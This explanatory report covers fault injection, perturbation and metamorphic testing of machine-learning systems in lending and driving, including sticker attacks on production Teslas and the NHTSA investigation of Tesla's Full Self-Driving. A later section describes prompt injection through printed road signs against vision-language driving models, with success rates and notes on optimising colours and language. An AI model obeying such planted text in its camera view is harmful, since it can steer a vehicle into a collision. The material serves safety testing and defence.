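# Fault injection and perturbation testing of machine-learning systems in finance and autonomous driving

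## What are fault injection and perturbation testing?

Fault injection tests a computer system by deliberately introducing an error into its hardware, software or internal values and observing how it responds. Perturbation testing makes a controlled change to the system's input, such as adding fog to a camera image or altering one field in a loan application, and leaves the system itself unchanged. Both methods check whether the output stays acceptable.

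Both methods are particularly useful for machine-learning systems, which derive their behaviour from training data rather than from rules written by a programmer. A programmer can inspect a written rule for cases it leaves out, but inspection reveals much less about a neural network, the kind of model behind most camera-based driving software. *Validation Frameworks for Self-Driving Vehicles* (Concas, Nurminen and colleagues, 2020) describes understanding what every layer of a complex network is doing as very hard, if not impossible. Testers therefore change something and observe how the system responds. This testing is important in driving and finance because a model's output quickly leads to an action, such as a car braking, a lender declining an application or a card payment failing.

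### Faults, errors and failures

The vocabulary comes from dependable computing, the branch of engineering concerned with systems people need to be able to trust. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, published in 2004 by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, defines three linked terms. A *failure* is an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An *error* is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, such as a wrong number in memory. A *fault* is the known or presumed cause of the error. A fault stays dormant until it produces an error, and many errors never reach the outside of the system.

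*ML-based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles* (Jha, Banerjee and colleagues, 2019) gives an example from a simulated motorway. The test car was travelling at 33.5 metres per second, about 120 km/h, when a human-driven car moved into its lane. The safety margin (the distance the car could travel without a collision, minus the distance it needed to stop) shrank from 20 metres to 2. The injector then changed the throttle command from 0.2 to 0.6. The car accelerated, and even full braking could no longer prevent a crash. Here the fault being imitated is a processor disturbance or a software bug, the error is the false value 0.6, and the failure is the collision. The crash depended largely on the timing of the injection. When the researchers injected 5,000 faults at random, none produced a safety hazard, partly because the software recalculates its state many times a second, so a brief wrong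 value rarely lasts long enough to move the car. They therefore used a statistical model to select the dangerous moments, a technique they call Bayesian fault injection.

An invented example from lending has the same structure. The fault is in a bank's import routine, which writes a zero whenever the field for existing monthly repayments is empty. It has no effect as long as every record arrives complete. Suppose an applicant earns $3,000 a month and repays $1,500, but the repayments field is blank. The error is the debt ratio in the bank's record, which is 0 instead of 0.5. If the bank's limit is 0.4, the failure is that it grants a loan its own policy forbids. If the applicant repaid only $600 a month, the correct ratio would be 0.2, and the error would not change the decision.

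Fault injection starts this chain from inside the system, while perturbation testing starts it from outside. Avižienis and colleagues point out that an external fault can do harm only where the system already contains a vulnerability, which they class as an internal fault. If a car leaves its lane when a test adds fog, the fog triggered a weakness that was already in the software. Whether a fault is internal or external depends on what one calls the system. A dead patch on a camera sensor is an internal fault of the car, but for the perception network behind the camera it is just a strange input.

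Testers also choose perturbations in different ways. Random changes, such as statistical noise added to pixels, let them estimate how often a system fails under that kind of disturbance. Natural corruptions imitate ordinary conditions, such as glare, rain or a missing entry in a customer file. An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered to make a model give a wrong output. If it succeeds, it proves that the model fails on at least one input, but it doesn't show how often similar inputs would occur by chance.

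Some perturbations are too strong for a test to show anything useful. Lambertenghi, Leonhard and Stocco (2025), in *Benchmarking Image Perturbations for Testing Automated Driving Assistance Systems*, found 38 kinds of image perturbation in the literature and kept 32 for their experiments. They dropped rotation, for example, because a large rotation turns the road upside down and even a human could not tell how to steer from the picture. For the kinds they kept, they raised the strength until they could no longer make out the scene, and took the level just below as the maximum. This filter is still lenient, since it allowed black zigzag lines across the whole image. A *feasible perturbation* must meet a stricter condition, which is that it could occur in reality and obeys the rules of its domain. In bank data, some of those rules are arithmetic. For example, a debt ratio must still equal repayments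 divided by income after the change.

### From sensor to steering, and from customer data to decision

A self-driving vehicle turns sensor data into movement in stages. The data come from cameras, radar, lidar (which measures distance with laser light) and satellite positioning. In the generic design that Concas and colleagues describe, a perception unit uses these data to identify the shape of the road, the vehicle's position, road signals and obstacles. A planning unit chooses the route. A behavioural unit makes driving decisions, such as which lane to take and how to act at a junction, and a motion-control unit operates the mechanical parts. Sensors in those parts send feedback to the earlier stages. Some designs, called end-to-end, combine the stages in a single network that converts camera images into a steering angle.

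The human's role also differs. A driver-assistance system requires a person to supervise at all times, while an automated driving system drives without supervision under stated conditions. The same perception error may therefore occur with an attentive driver supervising or with no one supervising, depending on the system.

A bank's path from data to decision is shorter. The bank gathers customer data from the application form, the account history and a credit bureau's file, and its software calculates quantities such as the debt ratio. A model uses these to produce a score, often the estimated chance that the customer will not repay. The bank compares the score with a threshold and approves the application, declines it, or passes it to a human reviewer. Fraud detection follows the same steps faster, except that the model scores a transaction and the bank can block the payment.

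A tester can intervene at any of these stages. Later stages can correct or reduce an earlier mistake. For example, a controller may smooth out a brief jump in the throttle command, and a reviewer who calls the applicant may catch an incorrect income figure.

### Why ordinary test data miss these failures

The standard way to test a model is to hold back part of the data, run the model on that part and measure how far its outputs are from the recorded answers. Such a test set contains only what its collectors happened to record. In *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?*, Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues (2021) used a public set of 5,614 test images for steering models, all showing sunny weather. They also listed 32 things that can vary in a simulated driving scene.

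A model can perform perfectly under normal conditions and still fail when those conditions change. The lane-keeping model that Lambertenghi and colleagues trained completed all ten test roads in clear conditions in each of two simulators. With artificial fog at five strengths, it completed 54% of the runs in one simulator and 90% in the other. The gap between these results is a reason not to rely on a single simulator.

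Concas and colleagues use a calculation from the safety researcher Philip Koopman and his co-author to show that driving more miles does not solve the problem. If a million vehicles each drive for an hour a day, and society accepts one catastrophic failure every 1,000 days, then such failures must be a billion driving hours apart on average. A company would need several billion hours of testing to confirm that rate. In lending, a fault that affects one application in a thousand can lower a model's measured accuracy by at most a tenth of a percentage point, which is too little to distinguish from chance in a test set of a few thousand cases.

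### The oracle problem

After producing an unusual input, a tester has the harder job of deciding whether the output is wrong. Software engineers call the rule for deciding this a *test oracle*. In *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, Barr, Harman and colleagues treat the lack of automatic oracles as a bottleneck for automated testing in general. They compare every real oracle with an imaginary one that always gives the right answer. An oracle is *sound* if it accepts only correct outputs, so that it misses no failures, and *complete* if it accepts all correct outputs, so that it raises no false alarms. In general, no oracle can be both.

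*Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the correct output of a machine-learning system may be unknown, ambiguous or too expensive to obtain. On a foggy bend, for example, several steering angles are acceptable. In lending, a bank never learns whether an applicant it declined would have repaid, and a tester who invents an applicant has no real repayment outcome to check.

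Metamorphic testing, which three computer scientists (Chen, Cheung and Yiu) proposed in 1998, avoids the missing answer by comparing two outputs with each other. The tester takes a source input, applies a known change to obtain a follow-up input, runs the system on both, and checks whether the two outputs stand in the relation that they should. That stated relation is a *metamorphic relation*. *Gimitest* (2026), which describes a tool for testing decision-making programs that learn by trial and reward, defines it as a rule that covers every possible pair of inputs. In symbols, the rule is

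$$R_{\text{in}}(a, b) \Rightarrow R_{\text{out}}(f(a), f(b))$$

with $a$ and $b$ for the source and follow-up inputs and $f$ for the program. Whenever the inputs stand in the relation $R_{\text{in}}$, the outputs must stand in the relation $R_{\text{out}}$.

Two invented examples illustrate the method. In the first, a steering model outputs an angle of 4.0° for a clear image of a bend. The tester adds light fog to the image and requires that the angle change by no more than 1.5°. An output of 4.6° passes and 9.0° is a violation, and the tester does not need to know the ideal angle. In the second, a credit model gives a score of 640, where higher means safer, to an applicant with a monthly income of $4,000 and monthly repayments of $1,200, a debt ratio of 0.30. The tester lowers the repayments to $1,000, recalculates the ratio as 0.25, keeps all other inputs the same and requires that the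 score not fall. A new score of 655 passes, but 622 is a violation because lowering the repayments reduced the score.

Satisfying a relation of this kind is necessary for correctness but not sufficient. If the bend in the first example required 8°, then 4.0° and 4.6° are both wrong, but the test still passes. A test can also raise a false alarm, when the change alters the right answer and the tester mistakes a sensible response for a failure. In *From Untestable to Testable*, Terragni (2026) reports how often this happens in language tasks. His group ran about 560,000 metamorphic tests on three language models, including GPT-4, and on average 18% of the tests ended in a violation. The researchers checked 937 violations by hand and found that only around 62% were genuine. If that sample is typical, the true failure rate was nearer 11%. These figures do not carry over to steering angles or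 credit scores, where comparing two outputs is simpler, but a raw count of violations deserves the same suspicion there. The method is attractive because one relation can be used to check millions of generated tests without any human labels.

### Component-level and system-level failures

A component-level failure is a wrong output from one model, while a system-level failure is a harmful action or decision by the complete system. In the invented lending example, the fall from 640 to 622 is a component-level failure regardless of the loan decision. If the approval threshold is 630, it also causes a system-level failure because the applicant is denied the loan. If the threshold is 600, the applicant is still approved.

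For driving, *Mind the Gap!* (2021) compares component-level tests to the unit tests of ordinary software. It judges component-level tests ineffective for cars in production because engineers cannot trace how small prediction errors add up to a failure. To see this happen, engineers need a *closed-loop test*, in which the system's actions change the input it receives next, as in a driving simulator.

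Ul Haq and colleagues compared open-loop and closed-loop testing by running three public steering networks through 90 simulated scenarios in both modes. In the open-loop tests, the network received a fixed sequence of images and passed if its average steering error stayed below 2.5°. In the closed-loop tests, it steered the simulated car and passed if the car stayed within about a metre of the lane's centre. The researchers chose the two limits to match, since a car pointing 2.5° off course at 30 km/h drifts about a metre in 2.7 seconds, their cautious figure for a driver's reaction time.

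| Network | Unsafe scenarios in closed loop (of 90) | Of these, passed the open-loop test |
|---|---|---|
| Autumn | 76 | 40 |
| Chauffeur | 72 | 57 |
| Komanda | 76 | 53 |

Only two results showed the opposite, and in both the road was too short for the car to drift far. In one scenario the network's error never exceeded 1° on any image, yet the car ended up over 1.5 metres from the centre of its lane. Each image in a fixed sequence shows the road from the proper position, whatever the network's previous error. In a closed loop, a small error shifts the car, so the next image shows the road from the wrong place and the errors accumulate. These networks came from a public competition in 2016 and drove badly, so the share of unsafe scenarios doesn't indicate how safe cars on sale are. But errors can accumulate in any system that steers by its own camera. Five years later, *AD²* (2026), a study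 of attacks on end-to-end driving software, still describes most earlier work as confined to single modules or subtasks.

These results show that a system can fail even when no component makes a large error. Jha and colleagues injected faults at random, and the driving software recovered from every corrupted command, which shows that a component can also err without causing harm.

The 2018 crash in which an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona shows why the stages have to be examined together. According to *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026), the perception software detected the pedestrian about six seconds before impact but kept changing its label between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object, and the planning software never found a reasonable plan to avoid her. A test that counted only detections would have recorded a success. Uber had also switched off the emergency braking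 that Volvo had built into the car.

Banks also have a feedback loop, though a slower one. A lender sees repayment only among the customers it accepted, so its decisions this year affect the data it uses to train next year's model.

### Access to the system

The tests someone can run depend on how much of the system they can see. NIST (2025), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, has a heading for attacker knowledge. CADE's short digest of it, *NIST report unveils the tactics behind machine learning exploits*, describes a scale from white-box, which means full knowledge of the system, to black-box, which means limited access. A carmaker's engineers can do white-box testing, but an academic who buys the car usually can't, and an outsider testing a bank's system may see only its decisions.

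Outsiders often get around this with a *surrogate model*, a stand-in whose internals they know. They prepare altered inputs on the surrogate and then present them to the real target. An input *transfers* if it also succeeds against a system other than the one it was prepared on. Transfer can fail because two models trained on different data may have different weaknesses, so a result on the surrogate doesn't establish how the target will respond until someone tries the same input on it.

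### Deployed systems and the ranking of evidence

A deployed system here means one that customers use or that makes decisions about real people and real money. Examples include driver assistance in a car on sale, a robotaxi service open to passengers, and a scoring model that a lender uses on actual applications. A prototype on a test drive, such as the Uber car, does not count, even on a public road. Evidence about deployed systems comes in four grades, listed here from most to least direct.

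| Grade | Evidence | Driving | Finance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Field incident | A crash or dangerous manoeuvre in normal traffic | A wrong decision that reached a customer or a market |
| 2 | Test on a product | A production car on a closed track | Test cases sent through the live service |
| 3 | Test on a production model | A company's driving software in a simulator | The bank's own model, run on copied records |
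| 4 | Test on a research model | A public network in a simulator | A model that researchers trained on public data |

Jha and colleagues' throttle experiment belongs in the third grade because it used driving software from NVIDIA and Baidu. Ul Haq's and Lambertenghi's steering networks belong in the fourth.

The order reflects how directly a result bears on systems in use, and a high grade does not make a result easy to interpret. A crash happens once, under conditions nobody controlled, whereas a simulator can replay the same scene with one detail changed. People who test vehicles seem to regard the sources as complementary. For *In the Driver's Seat*, Song, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed nine testers at nine companies in six countries, and concluded that simulators, hardware rigs, proving grounds and public roads produce different kinds of evidence that do not replace one another.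 Simulation lets engineers run tests at scale and stage dangerous situations safely, but software simulation alone cannot expose hardware failures or delays. The sample is small, and seven of the nine testers came through the researchers' existing contacts. Still, their account fits the experiments above. A failure in a research model is a good reason to run the same test on a product, but does not establish how the product will behave.

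## Can altered road signs and markings mislead production cars?

Altered signs and markings have misled production cars, though less reliably than experiments on research models suggest. Several groups have used public models to design altered traffic signs and then driven real cars past them, which allows a fairly direct comparison. Most of these tests concern traffic sign recognition, the driver-assistance function that finds signs in the camera image and shows them on the dashboard or passes them to the cruise control.

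A *hiding attack* makes the software miss a real sign, and an *appearing attack* makes it report a sign that does not exist. Neither attack disturbs the camera itself, unlike glare or interfering signals.

### Early demonstrations, 2017 to 2020

Researchers found in 2017 that four black and white stickers on a stop sign could make a computer vision system classify it as a 45 mph speed limit sign, according to Claims Journal's *Electrical Tape on Sign Tricked a Tesla Into Speeding in a Test* (2020). The study, formally published in 2018, tested research models whose output did not control a car.

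*Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* (2019), from the Chinese technology company Tencent's Keen Security Lab, describes three experiments on Tesla's driver-assistance system, Autopilot, with software version 2018.6.1. The test car was a production model, which CyberScoop's *'Small stickers' were enough to trick a Tesla's autopilot to drive into the wrong lane* identifies as a Model S 75. In one experiment, stickers on the road surface caused the car to steer into the lane for oncoming traffic.

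The laboratory first found Tesla's lane recognition robust. Leftlane News' *Researchers use 'small stickers' on road to send Tesla Autopilot off course* suggests that Tesla had trained it on many broken or partly covered lines. Three small stickers still misled it. That training seems to have made this possible, since software that accepts faint and incomplete markings as a lane may also accept a few marks that are not one.

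Schneier's *Adversarial Machine Learning against Tesla's Autopilot* reproduces an abstract that mentions root access to the Autopilot computer, which means full control over it. Few outsiders have had such good access to a car. The experiment therefore shows what someone with inside knowledge could achieve, but not how easily a stranger could do the same.

The laboratory had made the windscreen wipers start by showing an image on a television directly in front of the windscreen. Tesla replied that no driver would meet such a situation, which amounts to saying that the perturbation wasn't feasible. On the lane test, Tesla replied that a driver can override Autopilot at any time and should always be ready to. In that reply, Tesla did not dispute that the software followed the stickers. The argument depends entirely on the supervising human, so it would not apply to an automated driving system,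 which drives without supervision.

In the remaining experiment, the laboratory steered the car with a wireless gamepad. Tesla said that updates in 2017 and 2018 had fixed the main vulnerability behind it. The Register (2019) reported that Tesla had seemingly patched the flaws, but Tesla mentioned no fix in its reply about lane markings. The result covers one car running software from 2018, which Tesla has since replaced many times.

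The next well-known test used a speed limit sign. McAfee's *Model Hacking ADAS to Pave Safer Roads for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) reports 18 months of work by the security company's research team. The team began with stop signs and a webcam in the laboratory, then switched to speed limit signs because, the team said, cars at the time did not yet use stop signs to trigger braking or any other automated feature. It then tested whether stickers on the signs would mislead two 2016 Teslas, a Model S and a Model X. Both had a Mobileye camera system with an EyeQ3 chip, part of what Tesla calls Hardware Pack 1.

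The stickers worked almost immediately, and the team then removed them one by one to find out how few were needed. One short strip of black tape on the 3 made the car read 35 mph as 85. The webcam model in the laboratory had been harder to mislead than the production system, but later studies found the opposite.

The misreading could affect the car's speed only if the car had an early version of Tesla's adaptive cruise control and a feature called Speed Assist, and the driver double-tapped the cruise lever to adopt the displayed limit. The car then began to accelerate by itself. MIT Technology Review's *Hackers can trick a Tesla into accelerating by 50 miles per hour* reports that both cars sped up by 50 mph, but according to McAfee, the driver braked well before the car reached 85 mph. Fortune (2020) adds that McAfee did not consider the issue a serious risk to motorists.

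McAfee could not reproduce the misreading in a 2020 vehicle with the latest Mobileye camera, though it called that testing very limited. Mobileye said newer versions of its system addressed the problem, but neither Mobileye nor Tesla announced plans to change the older cars. Tesla's newest models at the time no longer used Mobileye's cameras. The finding therefore applies to older hardware that remained in many cars already sold.

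Mobileye, quoted in Claims Journal, also said that autonomous vehicles would not rely on sensing alone but would check the camera against other data, such as crowd-sourced maps. If the map listed 35 mph for a road, a camera reading of 85 would be suspect. This defence does not require a better camera model. It would be less effective against a false temporary limit, because a map would not be expected to include one.

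### The same attacks on four car models

Tests on one or two cars cannot show whether a weakness is general. Wang, Xie and colleagues made the first large comparison in *Revisiting Physical World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (NDSS security conference, 2025). They prepared altered signs with three published attack methods, including the one behind the stop-sign stickers of 2017, using two public object detectors, YOLO v5 and Faster R-CNN, as surrogates for the cars' own software.

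The researchers tested stop signs and 25 mph speed limit signs on four production models, which represent at least 33.2% of the commercial sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. To avoid exposing any one manufacturer, they listed five models without revealing which one they had not tested. They ran all tests outdoors on sunny days between 1 and 4 pm, using a light meter to keep the brightness between 25,000 and 30,000 lux.

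Overall, the attacks succeeded much less often on these cars than earlier papers had reported for academic models. But some attacks worked every time against certain functions in certain cars.

The overall success rate was low despite the 100% individual result because attacks that worked on one car model or sign type did not reliably work on others. The overall rate covers only the cars, signs and attacks that the researchers chose, so it is not the chance that a passing car will misread an altered sign. For the owner of an affected car, the relevant figure is 100%. A carmaker would overestimate the general danger if it relied on the earlier papers, but could miss a complete failure in its own model if it relied on the low overall rate.

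The unsuccessful attempts are also limited evidence of safety, because they show only that signs prepared on two public detectors did not transfer to the cars. Someone who knew a car's machine-learning model could prepare signs for it directly, as Tencent's laboratory did with its access to the Autopilot computer.

An attack can transfer poorly because it is fitted too closely to its surrogate. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, measured this for SIB, one of the methods in the four-car study. They pasted SIB's false stop sign into 1,000 varied background images. The detector used to prepare the sign detected a stop sign in 98.6% of cases, but the rates for seven other detectors ranged from 0.5% to 20.4%. Altered card payments that a tester prepares on a surrogate fraud model may likewise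 fail to transfer to the real one.

### Spatial memorization

Wang and colleagues also discovered a feature of the cars' design that earlier studies had overlooked, which they call *spatial memorization*. Once a commercial system detects a sign, it stores the result until the sign no longer matters, for example until the car has passed the sign's position. This is useful because a car that detects a stop sign 40 metres ahead should still stop if a lorry then blocks the view.

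Memorization makes hiding attacks harder and appearing attacks easier. A simplified calculation shows how large this effect can be. Suppose the software examines a sign $n$ times as the car approaches and stores a sign after a single detection. Suppose also that the altered sign misleads the software each time with probability $p$, independently of the other times.

To hide a real sign, the attack must succeed at all $n$ moments, because one correct detection puts the sign in memory. The probabilities multiply:

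$$P_{\text{hide}} = p \times p \times \dots \times p = p^n$$

To create a false sign, it must succeed only once. It fails only if all $n$ attempts fail, which happens with probability $(1-p)^n$, so

$$P_{\text{false}} = 1 - (1-p)^n$$

With $p = 0.9$ and $n = 20$, hiding succeeds with probability $0.9^{20}$, or about 12%. A false sign succeeds with probability $1 - 0.1^{20}$, which is practically 100%. Counting individual images would give 90% for both.

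| Success at each moment | Real sign stays hidden (20 moments) | False sign enters memory (20 moments) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | under 0.01% | 87.8% |
| 50% | under 0.01% | over 99.99% |
| 90% | 12.2% | over 99.99% |
| 99% | 81.8% | over 99.99% |

An attack would need to succeed at about 96.6% of moments to hide a sign on half of all approaches, while 3.4% would be enough to create a false sign on half of them.

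Using metrics they developed for real systems, Wang and colleagues also found that hiding a sign is at least as hard as creating a false one, and that the two success rates can differ by 93.8 percentage points or more. In the simplified version, hiding is never easier, because $p^n + (1-p)^n$ is at most 1 for any whole number of moments, and the two are equally hard when there is only one moment. The gap in the worked example is 87.8 points, and it would be 94.2 with 27 moments instead of 20.

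They also found that scoring a model image by image can misstate the success rate for the complete system by about 50 percentage points. The simplified version gives an error of that size when $p$ is 0.5. The image-level score is then 50%, but hiding a sign almost never works and a false sign almost always does, so the score overstates the success of hiding and understates that of false signs.

The formulas exaggerate the gap because neighbouring camera images are not independent. A sticker that misleads the model in one image will probably mislead it in the next, because the two look nearly the same. If every image had the same outcome, both probabilities would be $p$, or 90% in the example. When a real car approaches a sign, the probabilities lie between these extremes, so $n$ is better understood as the number of clearly different views than as the number of images.

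Success also varies with distance, which an average doesn't show. Suppose an attack works 99% of the time at 19 moments during an approach but only 10% of the time at one other, perhaps when the car is very close. Its average success rate is almost 95%, but because a single reliable view of the sign is enough to defeat the attack, it hides the sign throughout only about 8% of approaches.

The protection also depends on the system storing a sign after very few detections. If the car in the example needed ten detections out of 20 to accept a sign, hiding at $p = 0.9$ would succeed over 99.9% of the time, because the model would usually detect the real sign only about twice. A false sign would still almost always succeed. Requiring more detections would help only against false signs that fool the model a small fraction of the time.

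An altered speed limit sign, such as McAfee's, combines the two types of attack, because the car must miss the true number and accept a false one. If the car reads 35 at one moment and 85 at the next, the outcome depends on which reading the software keeps. The two formulas do not cover that case.

UC Irvine's announcement of the study (2025) also reports the lead author's view that memorization makes it harder to make a sign disappear. This changes the priorities for testing, because cars with this design are more likely to detect a sign that isn't there than to drive through a concealed stop sign.

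### False signs on production cars since then

Ma and colleagues focused on false signs. Their method, DiffSign, uses an image generator to make posters that look like advertising or street art but that a detector misidentifies as traffic signs. Ningfei Wang and Qi Alfred Chen worked on both this study and the four-car comparison, so the later study is not an independent check of the earlier one.

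They first filmed printed posters outdoors at distances of up to 30 metres and ran a public detector on the recordings. On average, the detector reported the intended sign in 83.3% of images. The rate for a false stop sign fell from 85.4% in sunshine to 74.7% under cloud and 47.8% at night, but the rate for a false 5 km/h limit stayed above 96% in all three conditions.

The researchers then drove two production cars from leading brands past the posters on a sunny afternoon, ten times for each scenario. They placed the posters directly ahead or to the side. One of the cars does not recognize stop signs, so they mainly used the 5 km/h limit, and also tried a false "children crossing" sign on one of the cars. An observer in the back seat recorded a success when the false sign appeared on the dashboard or central display, which happened in 97% of the runs. After each run, the team moved the car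 away from the site to clear its memory, so that a sign still on the display would not be counted again in the next run.

Ma and colleagues used a newer method, which they had designed to transfer between models, and tested only false signs, which memorization favours. They also tested fewer cars and withheld the brands. Their high rate therefore does not mean that cars became worse after the four-car comparison. It does show that the low rate in that comparison came from the attacks available then and was not a limit on how often production cars can be misled.

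The 97% refers to recognition, and the study did not measure whether either car braked. A driver can ignore a false speed limit on the display, but it becomes dangerous if the cruise control adopts it. Ma and colleagues give the example of a car that slows suddenly to 5 km/h on a motorway and causes a rear-end collision.

In a simulator test of the effect on driving, the car stopped for the DiffSign poster in all ten runs and never for the posters from earlier methods. This was mainly because the detector recognized the DiffSign poster from far away, but recognized the older SIB poster only at short range, when the car had too little time to respond. A single late detection may therefore put a sign on the display without changing how the car drives, even though it satisfies the formula for false signs, which requires only one detection at any moment.

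Ma and colleagues also argue that memorization could raise the night-time success of the false stop sign from 47.8% of images to 100% of approaches. The simplified formula supports this, since seven independent moments at that rate would give 99%. The increase remains a prediction because the production cars were tested in daylight.

Human observers would notice many of the posters, though most would not mistake them for traffic signs. In a survey of 121 people, 21% thought the DiffSign image contained a real stop sign, compared with 90% for a genuine one. Only 41% thought the DiffSign image was one they might see in daily life.

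### Signs that give instructions

The attacks above work on detectors that choose from a fixed list of signs. Some newer research systems instead use a *vision-language model*, which takes images and text as input and produces text. In one such system, DriveLM, the model answers questions about what is ahead and whether there are pedestrians, and then about what the car should do. Such a model can read any words in the scene, including words unrelated to traffic law.

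Researchers first saw the problem in CLIP, a model that matches pictures with descriptions. According to *Not What You Asked For* (2026), a study of household robots, a handwritten label on an object made CLIP classify the object as whatever was written on the label. The study cites earlier work that traced this to specialized parts of the later layers of CLIP's image processor, which pass information about written words into the final comparison. It also cites a benchmark of 99 vision-language models, in which misleading text reduced accuracy by an average of 26%.

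Besides causing a model to assign a wrong label, a printed sign on the street can be used for *prompt injection*, in which text from an outsider overrides the instructions the model is supposed to follow. According to UC Santa Cruz's *Misleading text can hijack AI enabled robots* (2026), researchers had previously understood prompt injection as a purely digital problem, confined to text entered into an AI system.

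Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *CHAI*, tested such signs on DriveLM with either OpenAI's GPT-4o or InternVL2.5, a smaller model with public weights, as the underlying model. They searched for wording and colours that worked on one set of images, then measured the effect on images not used in the search. They counted a success when the model chose the action the sign was meant to produce.

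| Model in DriveLM | Target action without the sign | Target action with the sign |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.1% | 81.9% |
| InternVL2.5 | 33.1% | 51.3% |

Without the sign, InternVL2.5 already chose the target action in a third of cases, so the sign added only about 18 percentage points, compared with almost 80 for GPT-4o. Burbano and colleagues attribute the stronger effect on GPT-4o to its better text recognition. If they are right, improving a model's text recognition could make it more vulnerable, though two models are too few to establish a trend.

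In some scenes with pedestrians crossing, DriveLM correctly decided to stop despite a sign with an instruction to go on, but changing only the sign's colours reversed the decision. In a separate comparison using GPT-4o, well-chosen words in plain colours had a 66% success rate, and optimizing the colours raised this to 84%. The wording also worked in Chinese, Spanish and a mixture of Spanish and English, so bystanders may not understand a sign that misleads the model.

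The researchers then printed signs and photographed them with the camera of a small robotic car that had another vehicle directly in its path. GPT-4o produced an instruction to proceed in 4.3% of cases without a sign, 87.8% with a sign on the vehicle ahead, and 92.5% with a sign at the side. For InternVL2.5, the rates were 17.4%, 54.3% and 42.1%, respectively. One of GPT-4o's explanations stated that moving forward could cause a collision, then cited the sign as evidence that it was safe to proceed. As in the 2018 Uber crash, the system detected the hazard but did not make a safe decision.

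None of these experiments used a driving product. GPT-4o was a commercial product, but DriveLM is a research system and the robot is a laboratory vehicle, so the evidence belongs in the fourth grade. Newer models have replaced both models tested, and the researchers left models specially trained for driving to future work. The results are relevant to a manufacturer that lets a vision-language model choose a car's actions. They don't apply to the sign-recognition functions in the production cars above, because a detector with a fixed list of signs can't follow a written instruction.

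Text in a scene can also slow a model's response. *Overthink-Triggered Slowdown Attacks on LVLM-Based Robotic Systems* (2026) criticizes earlier work for studying only wrong answers and hijacked instructions, and examines text that makes a robot's model reason at unnecessary length. The paper studies robots, but the concern also applies to any vehicle that waits for such a model's answer. At 50 km/h, a car travels about 14 metres during each second of delay, so even a correct decision to brake can come too late.

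## What have glare, fog and interfering signals revealed about vehicle sensors?

Glare, fog and dust have shown that the software in cars already on the road may fail to detect that its cameras are impaired, or may detect it too late to warn the driver. Most of the evidence comes from a US investigation of nine crashes involving Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), a driver-assistance system despite its name. The evidence on lidar interference comes from researchers' experiments. In San Francisco, a power cut stopped driverless taxis without any reported fault in their sensors.

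### The investigation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, opened a preliminary evaluation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) system in October 2024. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) lists four crashes in which a Tesla had entered an area of sun glare, fog or airborne dust with FSD engaged. In one of them, the car struck and killed a pedestrian. Tom's Guide's *Tesla's 'Full Self-Driving' mode now under federal investigation after fatal crash* identifies the car as a Model Y and places the death in Rimrock, Arizona, in November 2023.

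In March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* describes this as the agency's highest level of investigation and often the last step before a recall. By then, according to its *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), NHTSA had counted nine crashes, with one death and one injury. It also planned to analyse six recent incidents that might be related.

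| | Preliminary evaluation (PE24031) | Engineering analysis (EA26002) |
|---|---|---|
| Opened | 17 October 2024 | 18 March 2026 |
| Estimated vehicles | 2,410,002 | 3,203,754 |
| Crashes listed at opening | 4 | 9 |
| Alleged defect | FSD does not fully detect poor visibility or respond to it properly | FSD does not detect that its own view is degraded and warn the driver properly |

The vehicle totals are estimates of how many cars have FSD, not of how many are defective. The second total is higher partly because it includes two more model years.

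The description of the alleged defect also became narrower. The version in NHTSA's 2024 letter of questions to Tesla, *Information Request ID PE24031-01*, would cover a car that warned its driver about fog and then drove badly in it. The 2026 version focuses on *degradation detection*, the part of the software that is supposed to recognise when the cameras are impaired and alert the driver.

NHTSA has not concluded that the cars have a defect, but it found that in the crashes it reviewed, FSD failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before impact. NHTSA also found additional crashes in Tesla's responses, and in each of these FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

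We cannot tell from nine crashes how often this happens. Tesla told NHTSA that limitations in its data and labelling had prevented it from identifying all relevant crashes uniformly, and NHTSA believes this may have led to under-reporting. Even a complete count would need to be compared with the number of times FSD drove through fog or glare without crashing, and with how human drivers perform in the same conditions.

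### Tesla's account

Most of Tesla's detailed answers are not public. In its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2024), Tesla asked NHTSA to keep the marked parts of its first response confidential permanently. It argued that competitors could use them to improve their own technology and that "nefarious actors" could use them to smear its brand. A later response has no public version, according to NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025).

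Tesla says publicly that FSD cannot drive the car by itself and that drivers must be ready to intervene at all times, according to Daily Journal's *US to probe Tesla's 'Full Self-Driving' system after pedestrian killed*. The company has also made much more confident statements. NHTSA's second letter, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), quotes 15 of them, including Elon Musk's claim that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions", and asks Tesla whether each is accurate. The agency also notes that the drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that FSD was impaired, or that they were responsible for intervening.

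Tesla began moving from cameras and radar to cameras alone in mid-2021, and developed degradation detection as part of that change. Musk's explanation, quoted by Jalopnik, was that radar had begun to reduce the signal-to-noise ratio, meaning it made the combined data less clear. An extra sensor does create a problem when it disagrees with the cameras, because the software must select which reading to use. Jalopnik objects that fog, dust and glare have little effect on radar or lidar. That is a fair point about radar, but fog scatters the light that lidar uses.

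NHTSA has asked for everything related to an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us", which it considers particularly relevant to the limits of a camera-only system. The title suggests that someone at Tesla saw a benefit in radar, but the title alone doesn't show what the evidence was.

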